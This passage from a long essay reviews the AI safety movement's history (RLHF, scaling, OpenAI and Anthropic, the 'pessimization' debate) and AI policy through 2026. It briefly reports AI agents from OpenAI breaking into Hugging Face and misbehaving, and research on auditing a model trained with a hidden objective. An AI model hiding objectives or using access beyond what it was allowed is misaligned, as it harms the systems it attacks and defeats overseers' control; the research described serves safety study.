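Still, the verdict is believable, because we can name specific things the early writers missed. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, so almost everything would depend on whichever system got there first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 for a much slower rise, and Ngo thinks events have proved him right. The early writers also mostly imagined a machine designed to pursue a goal. Companies instead trained enormous networks to predict human writing, and only later taught them to act.

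Mistaken beliefs about a technology undermine plans more than warnings. Yudkowsky could warn that an AI might resist its makers without knowing how it would be built. But he and his colleagues needed to know that to judge which research would make AI safer and which would mainly make it more powerful.

The sceptics did worse. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was surprised by how much people talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement that could do so much for the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it.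 He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it.

Matthews says he now trusts this group much more. He points out that at the end of 2024 two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, predicted the following year in AI very accurately, except that they underestimated the companies' revenue. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the movement, but his increased trust seems justified for the group's forecasts.

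Trusting the early AI safety movement's plans is a much bigger step than trusting its predictions. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj replies to Matthews that being right can sometimes make things worse. Virologists were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, and some of them then made viruses more dangerous in the laboratory to study them. In henryaj's view, many effective altruists who feared AI did something similar by taking key jobs at the companies speeding up its development.

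### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event hosted by Thiel and MIRI. Legg was an early LessWrong commenter and had given talks about the dangers of AGI. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had ever recommended. Thiel's fund then invested. But Mallaby also reports that Thiel's partner Luke Nosek did the most to bring about the investment, and the founders might have reached Nosek some other way.

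Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who did not want a single large company to control AGI. The next year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI a few months later.

Ngo calls this kind of reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope", where someone decides an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then becomes one of the main forces pushing the world towards it. One of his readers objects that Altman made no such mistake, because he simply saw a chance to gain power and took it. If so, the email is a poor example of bad reasoning, though it shows how easily an ambitious person can use the same argument.

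A clearer example comes from the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Donors gave OpenAI only about $133 million of the $1 billion they had pledged, according to TechCrunch, so the grant was a much larger share of its funding than the roughly 3% the pledges implied.

30 / 1,000 = 3%  
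30 / 133 ≈ 23%

An organisation that meant to be a minor donor had thus given over a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. OpenAI might have survived without the grant, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and someone else might have filled the gap before then. The grant also gave OpenAI the benefit of the movement's good reputation, and that effect is even harder to measure.

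### Training on human preferences

Success at some tasks is easy to recognise but hard to specify. A programmer would struggle to define a good backflip in code, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on choices like these. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

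First, people compare pairs of attempts. A second model, called the reward model, then learns to give each attempt a score that fits their choices. If *d* is the score of attempt A minus the score of attempt B, the reward model predicts that

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If two attempts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers attempt A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The robot then practises on its own, adjusting its movements to get higher scores, while people occasionally compare new attempts. People had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did.

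Christiano and others hoped this would be a first step towards "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to judge directly. For example, two AI systems might debate an answer in front of a human judge, each pointing out the other's mistakes.

But RLHF also solved a commercial problem. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions usually continue that way. OpenAI used RLHF to train models, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. In early 2022 it announced that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. More parameters usually make a model more capable, but to these raters RLHF had apparently improved the answers more than making the model over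 a hundred times bigger.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It used InstructGPT's methods and a lot of code from WebGPT, an earlier project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo, who was at OpenAI then, remembers his colleague John Schulman giving reasons to see WebGPT as alignment work, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Leo Gao, who also worked at OpenAI, says he argued at the time that this was obviously a bad theory of change.

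ChatGPT grew faster than any product before it and drew many billions of dollars into AI. People dispute how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano, defending the work, writes that ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo offers the InstructGPT result as evidence against this. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that the comparison probably overstates RLHF's advantage, because OpenAI had trained the small InstructGPT model to please the same kind of raters who then judged it. Ngo first said that this hardly affected his point, but later accepted that it might reduce the advantage a lot.

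The comparison also bears on Christiano's claim only if the large model had already learned from examples of good answers. OpenAI described it only as a GPT-3 model in its announcement. Ngo infers from a figure in the accompanying paper that it had received such training, and his argument depends on that inference. Hassabis also supports Ngo's argument, having said of DeepMind's own chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". RLHF probably made chatbots better and brought them about somewhat sooner, but no one has tested how well ChatGPT would have sold without it.

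Even if RLHF did speed things up, it may have been a sensible bet. In a later paper on summarising text, OpenAI researchers found that when they pushed a model too hard towards a high score, the score kept rising but people liked the summaries less. Yudkowsky, who thinks little of most alignment research, praised them for looking for this failure in advance. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him some way towards thinking that the work was reasonable at the time and looks bad only in hindsight.

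### Making the models bigger

OpenAI's first GPT model attracted little notice. Amodei, who led safety research there, helped push for much larger ones. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on", one strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that they had struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to make them stronger instead. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

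GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. To train GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, when a few dozen was still a lot. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted this would work and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, using its lead to make the model safe.

The chain broke at the second step. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei was among those who felt Altman had manipulated them over the decision. Researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies took notice, though most of their bosses did not act until ChatGPT came out. By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he told his colleagues they were falling behind. He started work on DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led the team that applied RLHF to its chatbot, Sparrow.

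Amodei's team also found "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve as it gets more data, computing power and parameters. As henryaj points out, these predictions made it far less risky for a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. OpenAI published the laws in January 2020. Ngo first cited this as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold anything back, but withdrew the charge when readers told him that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing the laws.

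### Faster now, slower later

Several people defended this work with an argument about timing. Suppose chips keep getting cheaper while nobody trains large models. When someone discovers how useful such models are, companies can make them a hundred times bigger almost at once, and nobody gets to study the stages in between. People in the field call the unused capacity an "overhang". If companies use up the overhang early, AI should improve more slowly later, when AI is more dangerous and extra time is worth more. Christiano made this case for both RLHF and larger models.

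Ngo objects that the number of chips isn't fixed. Impressive models attract investors, who pay for more chips. In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of economic growth in the United States. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the overhang, and later hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

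One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. According to the reader, its proponents claimed that AI would improve more slowly after becoming powerful, because fewer chips exist at an earlier date, and never denied that powerful AI would come sooner. The reader conceded that extra investment could undo this slowdown. Another reader thinks AI will probably start to improve itself just as spending on chips is growing fastest, which would be close to the worst possible timing.

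The original argument made sense for a small group whose work would not affect the chip market, but not once that work helped create one of the fastest-growing industries in history.

### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they distrusted Altman and wanted to put safety first. They also felt they had to hurry, because the cost of training a competitive model kept rising. Anthropic was meant to be a more careful alternative to OpenAI, as OpenAI had been to Google's DeepMind, but each new company also became another competitor in the race.

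Anthropic's first paper described a language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Its researchers wanted to make such an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo remarks that they first had to build the assistant, so they were developing a forerunner of a major commercial product under the name of alignment research. They could answer that they needed something realistic to experiment on.

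Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it to the public because it feared setting off a race. ChatGPT's release set one off months later. In March 2023 Anthropic still said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but it went on to build some of the most capable models in the world.

Supporters of Anthropic argue that it is good to have a careful company among the leaders, that Anthropic does good alignment research, and that it would probably back a pause. Ngo finds this reasoning circular. The company needs power because it will use it well, so it shouldn't sacrifice its competitive position for safety, and the good use keeps being postponed. He would feel better about Anthropic if it had made a scientific breakthrough in alignment. He also points out that Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped start the race he now wants Anthropic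 to win.

That last point is fair as history, but it has little bearing on what Amodei should do today, because someone who helped create a danger may still be right to work on reducing it. The supporters' argument is weakest on what would have happened without Anthropic. Its researchers would have gone somewhere else, perhaps to OpenAI, to universities or to non-profits that test other people's models, and each of these would have led to a different world.

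### Did the movement achieve the opposite of its aim?

Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, and he thinks the movement did this. It set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but in his view it did more for capabilities than almost anyone else and made little progress on alignment. He argues that people who so often get the reverse of what they intend should not be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world, since he thinks nobody can work that out reliably.

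Whether they got the reverse depends on how one measures it. Suppose researchers worldwide have done 100 units of capabilities research and 5 of alignment research, and a new project adds 5 units to each.

Before: 5 / 100 = 0.05  
After: 10 / 105 ≈ 0.095

The ratio of alignment research to capabilities research has now almost doubled, although the project advanced both equally and powerful AI will arrive sooner. But suppose the project also produces a popular product, and the resulting boom adds another 195 units of capabilities research.

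After the boom: 10 / 300 ≈ 0.033

In the second calculation, the project has made things worse. Defenders of the movement tend to think of the first calculation and critics of the second. Nobody can count such units, and a lot of work, including RLHF, belongs in both categories.

Some readers also dispute the word "pessimization". One says it should mean leaving things worse than if the movement had done nothing, and doubts that the movement did so. Ngo's supporters compare what happened with what the movement could have done instead, for example if its members had refused to work on capabilities at all. The movement's actions could easily have been worse than such alternatives but no worse than doing nothing.

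Another possible explanation for the lopsided result is that capabilities were easier to advance. Engineers could see within weeks whether a bigger model did better, and investors paid them to continue. Researchers trying to align a superintelligence had none to test their ideas on. Warning that a technology could be immensely powerful also makes some people want to build it. If this explanation is right, self-deception need not have played much of a role, and other strategies might have done no better.

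This is probably a large part of the truth, but it is a limited defence because the difference in difficulty was visible at the time. A plan to keep alignment ahead of capabilities should have allowed for that difference, which was a reason to be wary of projects that would help with both.

### Someone else would have done it

Many of those involved thought they were making the technology arrive only slightly sooner, since others were close behind. Ngo's best reply is that the others were often people from the same movement making the same excuse. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on chatbots like ChatGPT, and safety researchers had played a big part in all three companies.

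An example with invented dates shows why this matters. Suppose OpenAI could launch the first popular chatbot by November 2022, Anthropic by April 2023 and DeepMind by September 2023, while a company with no ties to the movement would need until November 2025.

| Who holds back | First launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | November 2022 | None |
| Only OpenAI | April 2023 | 5 months |
| Only Anthropic or only DeepMind | November 2022 | None |
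| All three | November 2025 | 36 months |

Staff at OpenAI can truthfully say that they brought the chatbot forward by only five months, and staff at the other two groups can truthfully say that they made no difference. Yet together the three groups brought it forward by three years. Each group is right about its own counterfactual effect, but the sum of those effects leaves out most of what they did together.

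The real gap may have been shorter. In 2021 Google had announced LaMDA, a chatbot built outside the movement, and could presumably have released it if it had seen a reason to. Hao thinks only OpenAI could have set off the boom, given its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. One of Ngo's readers guesses that the movement brought today's AI forward by two to four years at most. These are all guesses, and even the lowest would be a large effect for a few dozen people to have had.

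If someone else would have invented RLHF anyway, its inventors deserve little credit for making chatbots more polite and obedient, just as they deserve little blame for the boom. Companies had every reason to want chatbots that behaved this way. The same applies to most safety work that makes a product easier to sell. If we discount the harm from such work because others would have done it anyway, we have to discount the benefit too.

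### What else the movement built

The movement also trained hundreds of researchers and helped staff government AI security institutes. Its members founded METR and other organisations, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave. Many took lower pay to do this work.

Some of this work has passed tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the exercise artificial because the researchers had planted the objective themselves. The experiment does at least show that the tools can find a hidden objective when there is one, and that outside inspectors need more access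 than an ordinary customer has.

People inside the companies also changed some things. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff, commenting on Ngo's history, recalls that around 2018 the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about human extinction as science fiction. Changing this advice took months of internal argument.

The same sceptic accepts that the institutes and research groups exist but doubts that they have made anyone safer. Companies want reliable products, so they might have done much of this research themselves. Governments might have set up their institutes after ChatGPT anyway. A defender replied that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so no one could have prevented one. That is reasonable, but it means the movement's main successes are still intermediate steps towards preventing harm, whereas the acceleration has already happened.

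The record also leaves out people who deliberately held back, because it mostly covers the movement's most visible members, who were the most inclined to act. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, says that in early 2023 his group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts, and other ways to make them better at long tasks. The group decided not to publish these ideas because doing so would have advanced capabilities. Such ideas later became very important. Kulveit complains that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take, and that his group struggled to keep staff and raise money. Gao persuaded another group to keep quiet about a similar technique, and now isn't sure that it made any difference.

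### What the missing comparison rules out

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change his career if those choices had made the world worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too. He argued that today's AI systems could be much worse, for example by being far more willing to cause havoc or by reasoning in ways that no one can read. Ngo answered that this would mean evaluating the kind of counterfactual that he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck.

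Both men have a point, but settling whether the movement helped would require comparing this world with one in which Yudkowsky never wrote about AI. In that world, large language models might have arrived in 2027 instead, giving researchers more time to think. Or a company that had never heard of alignment might have built them first, with nobody on its staff to object. We can't know which would have happened, so no one is entitled to say that the movement made the world safer or more dangerous overall.

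Even single decisions are hard to judge, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 was a good one. It was what a cautious company should do. One of Ngo's readers, who considers it one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, suggests that if Anthropic had released first, Claude might now be the chatbot the general public uses, and Anthropic would have had much more influence over the public and politicians. But the race might also have begun several months earlier.

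The movement's smaller predictions are easier to check. Amodei expected OpenAI to hold back GPT-3 for a while, and Open Philanthropy expected to be a minor donor, but neither happened. Christiano and his colleagues expected RLHF to lead to better oversight methods, but so far it has mostly led to better chatbots. The people who made these plans could see them go wrong within a few years. That is good evidence that the movement had much less control over the effects of its actions than it had hoped, whether those effects turn out to be good or bad.

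### Leo Szilard and the bomb

In September 1933, in London, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction that could release enormous explosive power. This was five years before anyone discovered fission and twelve before the United States dropped an atomic bomb (Bernstein 1987, *Leo Szilard*). Szilard patented the idea, and the research group AI Impacts notes that he had foreseen its use in explosives by 1934. In 1936 the British Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret.

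People worried about AI have often held up Leó Szilárd as a model. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study in which Katja Grace examined whether he foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. His foresight is beyond dispute, but it is harder to say whether his actions reduced the risk.

Szilard first tried to keep the physics secret. In 1939 he urged other scientists not to publish their results on fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. He also feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt that August. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* recounts. Germany never came close to having a bomb, and the United States used the weapon on Japan even though Szilard had campaigned against it.

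henryaj thinks that Szilard comes out of the comparison better than the AI safety movement. He tried secrecy first and turned to building the bomb only when he believed that an enemy was already doing so. It isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions of dollars on training language models when OpenAI did. But Szilard's example is less reassuring than that, because he was wrong about how close his enemy was. He had good reasons for his fear and no way to check it, which is also true of many people who now worry about a race with China.

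Szilard was also lucky. When he looked for a chain reaction in Britain in the mid-1930s, he tried elements such as beryllium and indium but did not pursue uranium. According to Physics World, he later recognised that uranium work in Britain might have helped Germany get the bomb first. Leaving uranium alone may have been one of the most useful things he did, though he did not know that at the time.

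Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis have studied why Szilard and his colleagues had so little say over the use and spread of the bomb after doing so much to create it. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a review of their report, draws two possible lessons from it. The reviewer accepts the weaker one, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with, but isn't fully convinced of the stronger one, that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

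AI has since provided something like a test of the stronger lesson. Unlike Szilard, who could only petition the people in charge, Amodei and Hassabis run two of the leading AI companies. In September 2026 both said that AI development should slow down, but neither could make that happen alone.

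## AI rules, chip controls and company promises: intended and actual effects

Neither Amodei nor Hassabis could slow the industry alone, so most plans to slow it rely on governments or on joint promises by several companies. People have now tried enough of these plans to compare the results with what supporters expected. The fullest records cover American chip controls, California's safety laws, appeals for a pause, and companies' own safety frameworks.

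### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like these. Supporters of the restrictions expected a chip shortage to hold back Chinese AI, especially for military use. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

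The rules have changed so often that nobody has had long to observe any one version.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The first controls take effect, and Nvidia designs slower chips that fall just under the limits |
| October 2023 | The Commerce Department restricts those chips too |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody ever enforces |
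| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 sales case by case, where it used to presume refusal |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

The last change covers renting, since a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China, or from about twenty other countries, more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

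Renting remote access to chips had become a big gap in the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China at all.

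Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But some of China's shortage of American chips is now its own choice, because Beijing wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them that month (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

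Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones. Epoch AI put their average lag since 2023 at seven months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lag at six to seven. It also estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely, by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods that have already worked. By that estimate, following closely shortens the lag by about seven months, and chip controls do little to stop Chinese companies from doing so.

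A steady gap could mean that the controls have stopped China from catching up, or that they have done nothing and copying a good model takes about half a year. The best evidence that the controls have had some effect is that Chinese companies have gone to so much trouble to get around them, including paying smugglers, which they would not do if the chips were easy to buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but that could have delayed Chinese developers by a month or by a year.

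Huang's prediction is just as hard to check. Beijing's preference for domestic chips fits it well, but China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls.

Supporters see the leaks as a reason to tighten the rules. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Nvidia expects no loss of overall revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule will move computing power from Chinese companies to others, which is what supporters want. Kessler has defended controlled sales of H200s, saying they strengthen the American technology industry, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Neither side says much about safety in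 making its case. American companies gained some lead, and for most of the period they used it to build more capable models.

### California's two bills and the fight over state laws

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expected the bill to stop companies from cutting corners on the worst risks. OpenAI and many investors warned that it would drive developers out of California.

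The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirements.

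SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody found out whether either side was right about it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the big AI companies are still in California, though it requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. New York and the European Union now have similar requirements. Whether these laws have prevented any harm is unclear. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it could not have stopped them because it gives the state no power to hold back a model.

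The political reaction to AI rules is easier to see. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the state's AI safety law.

Opponents of state AI laws also sought federal help, with mixed results. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's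 company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires companies to give notice.

Utah considered a bill much like SB 53 that would have required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting fellow Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI bill that an industry group had asked him to veto. The same group counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast's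 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

SB 1047 explains only part of this. Investors learned from the bill that a single state could come close to regulating the whole industry, but the more than a thousand other bills in circulation also gave them plenty of reasons to organise. Much of the federal effort has been directed at Colorado's law, which was mostly about discrimination rather than catastrophe. We can only guess what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047. Outside auditors might have been inside the AI companies by the summer of 2026, when the companies' agents began to misbehave, or Congress might have reacted by overriding the states in 2025, when the votes against doing so were less certain.

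The industry's campaign may have backfired too. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, thinks the fight over the ten-year ban has made people suspicious of even modest proposals for a single national rule. He says people call them "a gift to big tech" before discussing what they would do (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026)). The leading bill in the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January.

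*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Matt Schruers, who leads the industry group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules burden small firms most. His group estimates that a national rule would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI. The states' experiments have also produced little data so far, and although they have shown which laws can pass, they haven't shown which ones make AI safer.

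### Appeals for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk. The signers expected labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules.

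No leading lab announced a pause. Musk registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it that July. By early 2025, companies had trained models with more than ten times the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Public opinion did shift. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But ChatGPT had come out just before the first survey, and many people were using a capable chatbot for the first time, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the letter. Governments also took small steps. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

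Some of what the signatories wanted from a pause happened without one. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, almost exactly six months after the letter, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months. But each company wrote its own rules, and no outsider had to approve them.

In 2026, people inside the AI industry made a different kind of appeal. In July, employees of AI companies asked only for the means to slow down, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei went further in September, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He said pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders check. He added that it "does not mean halting model training", according to The Business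 Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

This time some training did slow down. In September OpenAI said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and compliance work and was moving over 100 more. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

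Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares went on sale. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already told investors about one of more than a month, and lying in a prospectus is risky. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day and many funds had to buy it regardless.

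Three years of appeals may have contributed to this indirectly. Amodei gave two reasons for his new caution: AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners had no such incident to point to in 2023, and a real accident appears to have brought about within weeks a change that years of open letters had not. But people had a ready explanation for the accident partly because campaigners had spent years describing that kind of failure. Without them, the industry might have treated it as an ordinary security bug.

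It is even less clear what a pause in 2023 would have done. It might have produced common rules before the race began, but it might also have used up public patience on models that turned out to be fairly harmless, while chips kept accumulating. The usual objection is that China would have caught up, but ChinaTalk's analysis gives a reason to doubt that it would have done so quickly. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months by following American ones. If American companies then hold each finished model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies wait six months longer for something to follow, and the gap stays roughly the same. Limits on training itself would reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it. This argument holds only while Chinese companies are still mainly followers.

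*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Six weeks at one company is about a quarter of what the 2023 letter asked of everyone, so people who wanted a pause can see it as a first step or as a token gesture.

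### What companies promised and what they kept

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

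Unusually for an AI company, Anthropic has assessed whether its own policy worked as intended. When it published the third version in February, it explained that it had hoped the policy would force its staff to take safeguards seriously and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that reaching a dangerous capability would produce agreement about the risk, and that governments would help by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary (Anthropic, 2026).

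The voluntary policy worked best inside the company. To meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic built filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that followed with similar frameworks, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks when writing laws.

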